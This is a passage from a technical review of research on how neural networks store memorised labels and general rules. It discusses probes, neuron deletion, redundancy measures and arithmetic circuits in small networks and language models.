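The probe should therefore be compared with the same probe on an untrained network, which Ketha and Ramaswamy did in an appendix. The minimum-angle probe on random weights beat the fully trained network's own output at every corruption degree above 20%, so beating that output is not a demanding test. The probe usually did better still on at least one layer of the trained network, but not on the MNIST network at 80% corruption. With random weights, the probe could have exceeded even their most striking result, the rise from 32% to 83%.

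The follow-up introduces a linear probe that keeps only the strongest direction for each label. When the best layer of each network is compared, this probe did better on trained weights than on untrained ones for every network and corruption degree except AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80%. So training on mostly false labels does usually improve the layers, but by less than the gains in the table suggest, because the improvement has to be measured against the untrained network.

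For ResNet-18, training may add very little to the probe's accuracy. The probe did best in the earliest layers, which have 16,384 neurons, and its accuracy in the first of them was about the same before and after training. At high label corruption, a probe on these layers before training was more accurate than the network's output ever became.

Modular addition would make a cleaner test, because sums with the same answer don't resemble each other the way images of the digit 3 do. An averaging probe on a network with random weights should do no better than guessing, so any success on unseen sums would have to come from training.

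### Networks trained on nothing but random labels

At 100% corruption the labels contain no information about the classes, and the networks do no better than chance on test data. Yet when Ketha and Ramaswamy built probes from the true training labels, the probes reached 95% accuracy on MNIST from the last hidden layer, 69% on Fashion-MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%. They conclude that such networks retain a latent ability to generalise.

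"Ability" seems too strong a word. The network could not have learned which images belong to the same class, and the probe learned that from 60,000 true labels. The network transformed the images in a way that kept the classes separable, which a network with random weights also does. The result shows that memorising random labels doesn't destroy the information that separates the classes. That information is not a hidden rule that the network had learned.

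The control doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from training. With true labels, a probe on at least one layer of every trained network did better than a probe on the untrained network. This is a lenient test, because a network with several layers has several chances to pass it, but random labels can plausibly teach a network something about images in general. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed that the first layer's weights come to line up with the main directions of variation in the images. In some settings, this made later training on fresh images faster, even after they corrected for the size of the weights.

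### One layer, two kinds of answer

Applying the probe to the training images shows more about memorisation. Ketha and Ramaswamy used the best layer's probe to relabel the training set, then trained the network further on the new labels. For the MNIST network at 80% corruption, the probe classified most new images correctly but gave the true digit for only 7.75% of the training images with false labels. It left the true labels unchanged.

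The probe may have produced the false answers by memorising labels itself, since every training image helped to define the subspace of its label. Another experiment makes this unlikely for MNIST. Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted the probe to false labels on a network trained only on true ones. At 80% corruption, the probe matched barely more of the false labels than the network's own output did, so it can't memorise them alone. On AlexNet, the probe matched the false labels with high accuracy. They treat this as a latent ability of the network, but by Hewitt and Liang's reasoning, the ability belongs at least partly to the probe.

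In the MNIST network, the activity of the same layer mostly reflects the true class for new images and the false label for memorised ones. Liu and Lu found the same coexistence in arithmetic, but the MNIST result concerns a whole layer and doesn't show whether the same neurons are involved in both.

Relabelling helped when the probe corrected more labels than it spoiled. For the convolutional network on MNIST at 80% corruption, the probe corrected 72% of the false labels and spoiled 2.5% of the true ones, and further training raised test accuracy. For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 20% corruption, it corrected 6% and spoiled 24%, which nearly doubled the number of false labels, and test accuracy fell. The retrained networks generally did no better than the probes that had relabelled their data. The procedure used a fifth of the test images, with true labels, to choose the layer and decide when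 to stop.

The follow-up describes a simpler repair that needs no further training. It replaces the network's output weights with the linear probe's directions, one per label, and sets the constants to zero, so the network gives exactly the probe's answers. In most cases this raised test accuracy at once. The share of training labels that the edited networks matched was roughly the share that were true, so the memorised answers had largely gone from the output. The edit failed on ResNet-18, where no probe on a late layer did better than the network itself. When Ketha and Ramaswamy made the edit at epoch 40 and kept training with the false labels, accuracy often declined again.

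The edit shows that a rule can be extracted without knowing its form. It deletes no neurons, uses no correct labels and relies only on the assumption that images of the same class produce similar activity. That assumption is still a kind of prior knowledge, and it doesn't hold for a task like modular addition before training.

### Where label noise does its damage

If replacing the output weights is enough, the wrong labels can't have damaged the hidden layers much. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) tested this without using a probe or true labels. They compared networks using information imbalance, which measures whether images that are neighbours in one layer are also neighbours in another.

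For each of N images, find its nearest neighbour according to the activity in layer A. Then rank all the other images by their distance from the first one in layer B, starting from 0, and look up the rank of that neighbour. The information imbalance is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × the average rank

The result is 0 if A's neighbours are also B's neighbours, and about 1 if the two layers are unrelated, because the average rank is then about N/2. With 2,000 images and an average rank of 100, it is 0.1. The measure is asymmetric, and A is the more informative layer when Δ(A → B) is smaller than Δ(B → A).

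Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, and convolutional networks on CIFAR10. They compared the last hidden layers of networks trained on clean labels with those of networks trained on moderately noisy ones. As the networks grew far beyond the interpolation threshold, the imbalance fell towards zero in both directions, so label noise had almost no effect on which images were neighbours. But the final scores of two very wide networks trained on the same noisy labels from different starting weights still differed, and they differed more as noise increased.

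This fits Ketha and Ramaswamy's explanation that the information survives but the output does not reflect it. But noise might also leave a very wide layer unchanged because training as a whole changes it little. On MNIST, Umar and colleagues found that the hidden layers of networks trained on clean labels also became equivalent to random features, the activity of a layer whose weights are random and fixed. Such a layer is robust to label noise because it has learned little from any labels.

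In other networks, label noise may also affect earlier layers. In *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026) combined layers from networks trained on clean and noisy labels. Replacing the early layers of a noisy network with clean ones drastically reduced memorisation and improved generalisation, although deeper layers still mattered more for memorisation.

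### Features worse than random

Umar and colleagues also trained networks on purely random labels. They then fitted classifiers to predict the true digits from hidden layers trained on true labels, hidden layers trained on random labels, and hidden layers with fixed random weights. The layers trained on random labels gave lower test accuracy than those with random weights at all three ratios of parameters to examples they tried (about 5, 20 and 30), though the gap shrank as the ratio grew.

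This conflicts with Ketha and Ramaswamy's control, in which some layer of every trained network beat the untrained network. It is compatible with the 95% accuracy they got on MNIST from a network trained on random labels, because a layer can support 95% accuracy and still be worse than a random layer.

Depth could explain part of the difference. Umar and colleagues' networks had a single hidden layer, which had to represent the images in a way that let the output fit the random labels. Consistent with this, *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) found that even the last of three hidden layers became aligned with shuffled labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy could pick the best of several layers. Maennel and colleagues found that the later layers specialise in the random labels, which can slow later training and hide the benefit from the first layer. However, the 95% came from the last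 hidden layer, where specialisation should have done the most harm. Maennel and colleagues also report that training on random labels lowered final accuracy on true ones, even when the later training was faster, which is closer to Umar and colleagues' result.

The two groups also used different classifiers and different amounts of data, so their results may conflict because of these differences rather than because of the networks. Fitting the same classifier to every layer of the same networks, before and after training, would show which explanation is right. The conflict matters little when only some labels are wrong, because the network can still learn from the true ones.

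### Why the probe cannot locate the rule

A whole-layer probe can show that a layer contains information about the true classes, but not how many neurons carry it. Rotating all the activity about the origin can move information from many neurons into one without changing angles, distances or principal components.

In the two-neuron example, images of a 7 activate both neurons, for instance as (1, 2). Rotating every point by 26.6 degrees turns this into (0, 2.24), so only the second neuron responds to a 7. The rotation doesn't change any angles, so the minimum-angle probe makes the same predictions as before. Its accuracy would be the same whether a single neuron represented each class or all 2,048 neurons shared them. Information imbalance can't distinguish these cases either, because it depends only on distances, and Umar and colleagues prove that rotations don't affect it.

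The minimum-angle probe tended to work best in the widest layers, but this may not show that many neurons help store a rule. Wide layers also work better when their weights are random, so the advantage could come only from how much information about the image they keep. The linear probe's directions have one entry per neuron, so one could count how many entries are large, but a neuron can have a large entry for every class simply because it is very active.

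Ketha and Ramaswamy mention a more relevant parallel from neuroscience. In experiments on rats and mice, decoders that read only some of the neurons in a brain area did better than the animals. The corresponding test for a neural network would be to fit probes to random subsets of its neurons. If probes on a small random subset did nearly as well as probes on the whole layer, that would suggest redundancy.

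## Removing neurons and measuring what groups of them carry

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) found, in tests on 30 image networks, that a probe fitted to a small random subset of a layer's neurons often does nearly as well as one fitted to the whole layer. Other researchers have deleted neurons at random, deleted only those that a particular answer depends on, or measured what a group of neurons predicts jointly. Their results depend heavily on the task. Some image classifiers hold several copies of what they have learned, while a network trained on a simple logical rule stored it in six neurons.

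Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used networks that are small by today's standards. They are therefore better evidence of how a network can spread a rule across many neurons than of how current models do it.

### Random samples of a layer

Nanda and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and recorded the activity of the last hidden layer on images from other datasets. They then fitted linear probes to five random subsets of the neurons at each subset size. In ResNet50, which has 2,048 neurons in this layer, probes on a random fifth of them came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10.

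To compare networks, they defined a score for diffused redundancy:

DR = 1 − f/N

N is the number of neurons in the layer, and f is the smallest number of neurons at which random subsets reach, on average, a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. For ResNet50 on CIFAR10, DR is 0.90 at a share of 90%, so about 205 randomly chosen neurons are enough. The table converts the DR scores for five networks into numbers of neurons. These numbers are rough because only a few subset sizes were tested.

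| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 2,048 | 102 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

On the two tasks with fewer classes, between about 50 and 200 neurons were enough, even though the widest layer has more than ten times as many neurons as the narrowest. The tasks with about 100 classes needed many more, up to 80% of the layer. How redundant a layer is can therefore depend heavily on the task. As the subsets shrank, a few classes accounted for most of the loss in accuracy.

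Nanda and colleagues also compared random subsets of k neurons with random projections, which combine all the neurons into k numbers using random weights. The subsets did clearly better. For a linear probe, a random projection amounts to rotating the layer's activity at random and then picking k neurons. Such a rotation makes no difference to a probe on the whole layer, but it does make a difference when only k neurons are kept, which suggests that the redundancy belongs to the individual neurons and is not only a result of the activity having few dimensions.

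Redundancy seems to depend more on a layer's width than on the details of training. In a ResNet50 retrained with only eight neurons in its last hidden layer, a probe needed more than 90% of the layer. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, hardly changed the redundancy at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8. A wide layer with random weights would probably also score well, so this measure, like other probes, needs a comparison with an untrained network.

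### Copies whose errors average out

A new probe fitted to each subset of neurons can compensate for the missing ones. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues avoided this in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) by keeping the network's own output weights. They kept a random subset of neurons in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and measured the test error, using 500 samples for each subset size.

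Copies can improve a network if their errors are independent. Suppose four neurons should all report the value 1, but report 1.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. Their average is 1.05, which is closer than most of them are individually. In general, if each copy has an error of typical size σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n copies has an error of typical size

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With independent errors, ρ is zero and this is σ/√n. The table uses σ = 0.4.

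| Copies | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Four times as many independent copies halve the error. If the errors are correlated, extra copies soon stop helping.

Doimo and colleagues found the square-root pattern in trained networks. They measured how far the test error was above that of an ensemble of 20 networks, because averaging can't remove mistakes that all the copies share. This excess fell roughly as 1/√w once w, the number of neurons kept, passed a critical size. Below that size it fell faster, because each added neuron still contributed something new.

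| Task | Neurons in last hidden layer | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even MNIST digit | 512 | about 50 |
| CIFAR10 | 512 | about 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 |

The square-root pattern alone would be weak evidence of copies, because classification error need not be proportional to the noise in the neurons. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work in which error fell as 1/w in networks trained without weight decay. They also tested for copies more directly, using linear regression to predict the whole layer's activity from one subset of its neurons. Above the critical size, the prediction was almost perfect, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated across neurons.

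The copies are whole groups of neurons, not single neurons. A subset below the critical size makes mistakes on the training set, so each neuron in a group contributes something the others lack. The exact solution for modular addition has a similar form. For P = 113, one complete set has 504 neurons, nine at each of the 56 frequencies. The widest network that Liu and Lu trained has 4,097 neurons, enough for eight such sets.

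Copies appeared only when the networks were trained with weight decay and reached zero training error. On CIFAR10, removing weight decay prevented them. On ImageNet, Doimo and colleagues widened the last hidden layer of ResNet50 to 8,192 neurons, but the training error stayed at about 8%, and even half of the layer could not reconstruct the rest. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a thesis written in 2022, links the critical size to the interpolation threshold, so that a group has to be about as wide as the narrowest network that fits the training set.

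This is compatible with the redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found in ImageNet networks, because their test was less demanding. Their probes only had to separate the classes of a smaller collection, while Doimo and colleagues required a subset of neurons to reproduce everything in the layer.

Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, found that the effect of network size on memorisation similarly depends on whether the network fits the training set. They scored memorisation of an example as the accuracy on it when it is in the training set minus the accuracy when it is left out. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose with depth until the networks fitted almost all the training images, then fell slightly as depth increased further. On ImageNet, where the networks never fitted all the training images, the average score kept rising with size.

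### Memorised labels break more easily

Doimo and colleagues trained on true labels, so their results leave open whether a network also copies what it has memorised. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had deleted neurons from networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, with different shares of the labels shuffled. In convolutional networks, they deleted whole feature maps (the output of one filter across the image). As they removed more units in random order, training accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised shuffled labels. Adding random noise to every unit gave the same result.

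The same difference appears among networks trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 of them on CIFAR10, and the five that generalised best withstood the deletion of neurons better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks trained with various settings, the correlation between robustness to deletion and test accuracy was 0.914.

A network can withstand the deletion of neurons without having learned a general rule, as Morcos and colleagues showed in an experiment with dropout. Networks that had memorised random labels under dropout withstood deletion up to about the fraction of neurons that dropout had switched off, but became much more fragile beyond it. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a network can store just enough copies of a memorised label to withstand the dropout used in training.

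They also tested whether the neurons that look most meaningful are the most important. Their selectivity score compares a neuron's average activity on the class that activates it most with its average on the others. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. On MNIST, the correlation between this score and the damage from deleting the neuron was only 0.095. On CIFAR10 it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Class selectivity is an even worse guide to a neuron's importance here than periodicity was in the arithmetic networks.

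### Five neurons for one wrong label

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked for the neurons behind individual answers. They trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR10 with 10% of the labels false. For each of 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled training images, they repeated the following steps:

1. Use gradients to find the channel whose removal should most increase the error on this image while keeping the error on other images low.
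2. Set that channel to zero.
3. Stop if the network's answer for the image has changed.

To avoid selecting channels that mattered only for one exact pattern of pixels, they added random noise to the image and averaged the output over five noisy versions. On average, they had to remove 5.1 channels to change the network's answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For over 90% of the mislabelled images, removing fewer than ten was enough. Removing the channels for mislabelled images also harmed performance on the rest of the training set less than removing those for correctly labelled images.

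Maini and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons holds each memorised label. But the number of neurons that must be deleted to change the network's answer also depends on how far the label's score is above the next-highest score. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of a false label, and the true class scores 7.5. Deleting three of the ten changes the answer, although all ten held part of the memorised label. If the best competing class scored only 2.5, as might happen for a clearly recognisable image with its true label, it would take eight deletions. Mislabelled images probably often have a strong competitor, because the network has also learned what their true class looks like. The experiment therefore shows that memorised answers are easy to disrupt, but it may underestimate how many neurons hold them.

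The mislabelled images must also share neurons. The training set contained 5,000 such images, so giving each one its own five channels would require about 25,000 channels, and a ResNet-9 has a few thousand at most.

### The dispute over late layers

A common view held that early layers learn general features and late layers memorise. The best evidence comes from Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 with some of the labels shuffled and no weight decay. At each layer, they measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the images by their true classes and by the shuffled labels. After the network had memorised the shuffled labels, its early layers still grouped the mislabelled images by their true class. Only the late layers grouped them by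 the false label, and the change from one layer to the next was abrupt.

They then replaced the last convolutional layer's weights with those from earlier in training and left the other layers unchanged. This restored more than 90% of the test accuracy the network would have had if training had stopped at the best moment.

Maini and colleagues did similar experiments but measured accuracy on the mislabelled training images. Restoring earlier weights in the final layers had little effect on this accuracy. In another test, they reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last ones, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their false labels, even though the retrained layer had not been trained on those images since its reset. The other layers must have held enough information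 to reproduce the labels. If the network doesn't recover the false labels, that doesn't prove the reset layer had stored them, because the layer might have settled on different weights.

These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Restoring a late layer can repair the answers to new images without erasing the traces of memorised images elsewhere. The two groups also used different networks and data, and Maini and colleagues found that the most important layers changed with the architecture. They also found that, in every layer, the 10% of images with false labels pulled on the weights during training about as hard in total as the other 90%, mostly in the opposite direction. That makes a clean division between layers unlikely in their networks.

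In Stephenson and colleagues' image networks, correctly labelled images dominated the early weight changes because images of a class share features, whereas the effects of shuffled labels mostly cancelled out. The networks briefly gave many mislabelled images their true labels before memorising the false ones. This is further reason to doubt that image classifiers learn false labels first, the way Liu and Lu's arithmetic networks did.

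### A rule in six neurons

Sparse parity is the clearest counterexample to the idea that general rules spread widely. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, always in the same positions. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 correctly labeled examples. The networks grokked, meaning that they fit the training examples long before they generalized to new ones.

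To find the neurons responsible, Merrill and colleagues ranked them by the size of their incoming weights and deleted as many of the lowest-ranked as they could without changing any of the network's predictions. The remaining subnetwork was orders of magnitude smaller after the jump in test accuracy than before it, with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons in five runs.

They then traced these neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, their weights were about the same size as the other neurons' weights. Then they grew rapidly while most of the others shrank towards zero. By the end of training, these neurons alone reproduced the network's predictions, and the other neurons together reproduced them less well than before. The other neurons therefore did not hold a second copy of the rule.

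The sizes 6 and 8 match constructions that Merrill and colleagues worked out by hand. Three signs have eight combinations, so eight neurons can each recognise one combination and push the answer towards +1 or −1. A modified version needs six. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the trained networks use something similar, but their only evidence is that the sizes match. The eight-neuron version is close to the local scheme that Hinton and colleagues contrasted with distributed representation in 1986, since losing one neuron would leave an eighth of all inputs with no neuron to recognise them.

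If small transformers trained on arithmetic are a guide, the large early subnetwork did more than look up memorized answers. Before grokking modular addition, such a transformer got some unseen sums right. The share it got right matched the share it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling the result.

The evidence is limited to five runs, one kind of network and a test set of 100 inputs, though the pattern also held with weaker weight decay and with four relevant signs. It is still hard to dismiss, because the networks met both of Doimo and colleagues' conditions for copies, weight decay and a fitted training set, and were far wider than necessary. Yet training shrank the surplus neurons instead of turning them into copies.

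### Why parity stays small and addition spreads

One possible explanation is that parity has a small exact solution and modular addition does not. That is wrong, because three ReLU neurons and a constant list can add modulo any P. Give answer c the score

c · [ReLU(a + b) − P · ReLU(a + b − P + 1) + P · ReLU(a + b − P)] − c²/2

The bracket equals the correct answer, which is a + b if the sum is below P and a + b − P otherwise. If s is the value of the bracket, the score c · s − c²/2 is largest when c = s. For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the bracket is 6 − 10 + 5 = 1, and the answers 0 to 4 get scores of 0, 0.5, 0, −1.5 and −4.

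Training is unlikely to find this network because, for P = 113, some of its weights exceed 12,000, while the correct answer leads the next best by only 0.5. Weight decay strongly penalises such a solution, and the waves that Liu and Lu found get a much larger lead from weights of the same total size. For parity, a handful of neurons with small weights is enough. So the number of neurons a trained network uses probably depends less on how few can compute the rule than on how many are needed to get a clear lead from small weights. Even for parity, none of Merrill and colleagues' training runs reached the smallest possible network, a solution they give with four neurons.

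A network that uses one neuron for each combination of k relevant signs needs 2ᵏ neurons, which is 8 for k = 3 but 1,024 for k = 10. A parity rule with many relevant inputs might therefore also occupy a large part of a network, although each neuron would still handle only one combination.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) tests several mechanisms borrowed from neuroscience on two tasks, sparse parity and a classification task with noisy labels. In the second task, points in 40,000 dimensions form four clusters, with two opposite clusters for each class, and 5% of the training labels are false. Unlike in sparse parity, no small set of inputs determines the answer, so the network has to find the directions along which the clusters lie. The most helpful mechanism adjusted each neuron's threshold so that all neurons were active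 about equally often, which prevents the network from relying on a small number of them. This suggests that keeping many neurons in use during training can help even when the final rule needs only a few.

### Predicting more together than singly

Deletion experiments show what happens without a neuron, but not whether the neurons say more jointly than they do one at a time. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this with a score called Ψ:

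Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σᵢ I(Yᵢ; V′)

Here V is a summary of the whole group's activity, V′ is the same summary one step later, and Yᵢ is the current activity of neuron i. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much can be learned about B from knowing A. Ψ is therefore the information V provides about V′, minus the sum of the information each neuron provides about V′ on its own.

Redundancy lowers the score because the formula counts shared information once for every neuron that has it. The table shows three simple cases, measured in bits, in which the summary stays the same from one step to the next.

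| Neurons | Summary | Summary predicts | Neurons predict separately | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one bit | That bit | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 | −2 |
| Two neurons with different, unrelated bits | Both bits | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| Two random bits | Whether they match | 1 | 0 + 0 | 1 |

A positive score shows that the group predicts something its neurons do not predict on their own, but a negative score does not rule this out. If three more neurons each stored whether the two random bits match, Ψ would be 1 − 3 = −2, even though the original pair would still reveal the match only when taken together.

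Rajpal and Goodman's network had to predict the next step of a point moving through a three-dimensional system, such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor. Its input was a random ten-dimensional projection of the point's position. This input went into 500 neurons with fixed random connections, then through a narrow trained layer, the bottleneck. V was a three-dimensional summary of the bottleneck, and the Yᵢ were the 500 fixed neurons. Rajpal and Goodman trained the network on three systems and tested it on three others. Without the bottleneck, it fitted the training data but failed on new projections and new systems.

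During training, the prediction error fell steadily, while Ψ first fell and then rose to a maximum. Networks generalised better when the summary predicted its own future well. Among networks where it did so equally well, those whose single neurons predicted the summary's future poorly generalised better. Rajpal and Goodman found a similar fall and rise in Ψ in brain recordings from eight rats learning a maze.

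This result is suggestive, but it does not directly measure how trained neurons share a rule. The weights of the 500 neurons never changed, so any change in Ψ came from the bottleneck learning to read them differently. Their mutual information estimate captures only linear relationships, so Ψ can come out too high if single neurons predict the summary nonlinearly. The task had no false labels, so a low score at the start of training does not necessarily mean the network was memorising individual examples. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a high Ψ is necessary for generalisation.

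### Copies, parts or mixtures

The designs differ in which of the three senses of "distributed" they can detect.

| Design | Copies | Parts | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on random subsets (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes, for the task tested | Only indirectly, when small subsets fail | No |
| Random subsets with the original output weights (Doimo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, within a group | No |
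| Deletion in random order (Morcos and colleagues) | Not separately from parts | Not separately from copies | No |
| Deletion until one answer changes (Maini and colleagues) | No | No | Partly |
| Smallest subnetwork that keeps all predictions (Merrill and colleagues) | Yes, by testing the deleted neurons | Yes, by testing the kept neurons singly | No |
| Ψ (Rajpal and Goodman) | They lower the score | Only if they predict more jointly than singly | No |

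Neurons that hold both part of a rule and some memorized examples are the hardest to detect, because deleting one removes both. Maini and colleagues came closest to detecting them, by recording how removing the neurons behind one false label affected the other training images. A fuller test would delete each neuron in turn and count how many new inputs the network then gets wrong and how many false labels it no longer reproduces. Neurons that scored high on both counts would be mixed.

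## Where general skills and memorised cases sit in language models

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on addition that included some false sums. They found that the model memorised the false sums by changing how neurons that already helped with correct addition responded to them. Yet in larger models trained on ordinary text, a few dozen or a few hundred neurons can control a general skill, such as adding numbers or matching a verb to its subject. Both findings can be true because a model may use few neurons for any one input but many across all inputs.

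A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or numbers) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, attention heads update these lists by copying information between tokens, and then a block of neurons updates each token's list separately. These neurons work much like those in Liu and Lu's networks. Many of the experiments use activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's activity from one run into another and see how the answer changes.

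### False sums on top of true ones

Du and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer from scratch to add numbers between 1,000 and 4,999, reading and writing one digit at a time. Of its 40,000 training sums, 2,000 had false answers, with every digit wrong. An eight-layer model learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require working out who Adam's mentor is. By the end of training, both models reproduced nearly all the false answers in their training data and got nearly all new questions right.

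The addition model learned the rule first. A third of the way through training, it correctly answered almost every sum that had a false label, although the training data never contained the correct answers to those sums. It began to reproduce the false labels only later. Liu and Lu's networks did the opposite, perhaps because of how modular addition works. Wang and colleagues pointed out that true examples in modular addition never share both an input and a label. In four-digit addition, sums that start with the same digits often have the same first digit in the answer, so the true examples can reinforce one another.

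After memorising the false sums, the model often still worked out the correct digit and then overwrote it. Du and colleagues found this with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activity of an earlier layer. One layer before the end, the lens gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the falsely labelled sums and the false digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The same thing happened in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a larger architecture that they also trained from scratch on addition.

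Memorised answers also relied on the intermediate steps of the rule. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the identity of Adam's mentor that a linear probe could detect in the model's activity, the model became less likely to give the memorised answer. A lookup table for the questions about people would not need to identify the mentor. The effect on correct answers to new questions was larger. Du and colleagues also traced which connections inside the model each kind of answer depended on. The connections needed for correct answers were often a subset of those needed for memorised ones.

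Du and colleagues describe the memorised answers as distributed, but in a different sense from Liu and Lu. Disabling the attention heads that read the first digit of each number harmed correct addition badly and memorised answers less. Disabling the heads that read the second digits harmed memorised answers about as much as before, but had little effect on addition. Du and colleagues conclude that a memory draws on many parts of the input and does not fail just because one part is missing. Some of this spread is unavoidable, since no single digit identifies one sum among 40,000. A memory could also draw on all eight digits and still occupy only a few neurons.

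### Exceptions inside a neuron

The more direct evidence about neurons comes from comparing the final model with a copy saved before the model memorised the false labels. One training example gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. In the earlier copy, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 7000 and 9000, and its activity for this pair was 2.07. In the final model, its responses to other sums were noisier but kept the same broad pattern, while its activity for this pair fell to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such exceptions outlier heuristics.

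They then replaced the activity of every neuron in a layer of the final model with the earlier copy's activity on the same sum. In the upper layers, this sharply reduced the model's support for memorised answers but only slightly affected how it handled new sums.

A neuron with such an exception is a mixture, like those in the toy networks described earlier. Deleting it would remove its support for every sum between 7,000 and 9,000, while restoring its old response would remove only the exception. This complicates the view that memorised cases are local and rules are distributed. Maini and colleagues changed an image classifier's answer to a mislabelled image by removing about five channels. A similar result in this model would not show that the removed neurons were used only for memorisation. Du and colleagues show the most influential neuron for several false sums, but we can't tell from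 this how many neurons each false sum altered.

Like frequency filtration, this patching changes what neurons do without deleting them, and it can be done without a theory of the rule. But it requires a copy of the model from before memorisation, and anyone who has that copy can use it instead. Patching would probably not help with Liu and Lu's networks, which started to fit the false labels first. The noise ratio was also much lower, at most 10%.

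### Which layers memorise flipped labels

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, had already asked which layers of a language model hold memorised labels. They changed 15% of the training labels in 12 text classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment, topic or hate speech, and fine-tuned four small pretrained models on them. They also fine-tuned each model on the original labels, then swapped layers between the two versions.

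Swapping a single layer usually removed less than 15% of the model's memorised labels. On the two tasks the researchers describe in detail, undoing memorisation completely required swapping 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. To see why, the researchers drew a line between the average activities of two classes and tracked where the mislabelled examples fell along it. The examples moved gradually from their true class towards the false one, starting in the first layers, so a swap in a late layer came after much of the movement had happened.

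Early layers mattered most for judging whether one sentence follows from another, while later layers played a larger part in topic classification. In general, the better a model generalised on a task, the later the layer where mislabelled examples moved to the false class. Du and colleagues' addition model fits this trend, since it added new numbers almost perfectly and produced the false answers mainly in its last layer.

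Layer swapping is fairly trustworthy here. When Dankers and Titov forced a model to memorise in two chosen layers, swapping identified those layers almost every time, while two other methods, probes and gradients, did much worse. But swapping replaces every neuron in a layer, so it can't show whether memorised labels and general skills use the same neurons.

### Numbers on a helix

Arithmetic is the best place to compare pretrained language models with Liu and Lu's networks, because the correct answers are known. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters. They found that the models' activity for a number a closely follows a combination of nine quantities:

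a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places the numbers along a line, and each pair places them on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line and one circle make a helix, so the whole shape is called a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model would combine their angles on each circle. For 27 + 35, the angles are as follows.

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Total | Angle of 62 |
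|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | 72° |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | 223.2° |

All four circles give the same angles for 162 as for 62, but the two numbers are far apart on the line.

Patching suggests that the models use this structure. In GPT-J, the model studied most closely, replacing a number's activity with the fitted helix raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the method doesn't find waves regardless of the data.

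This resembles the wave-based rule in the small networks, but the periods differ. Liu and Lu's waves suit a clock with 113 positions, whereas the language models do ordinary addition and their periods suit decimal notation. A wave with a period of 10 corresponds to the last digit, and one with a period of 2 distinguishes odd numbers from even ones.

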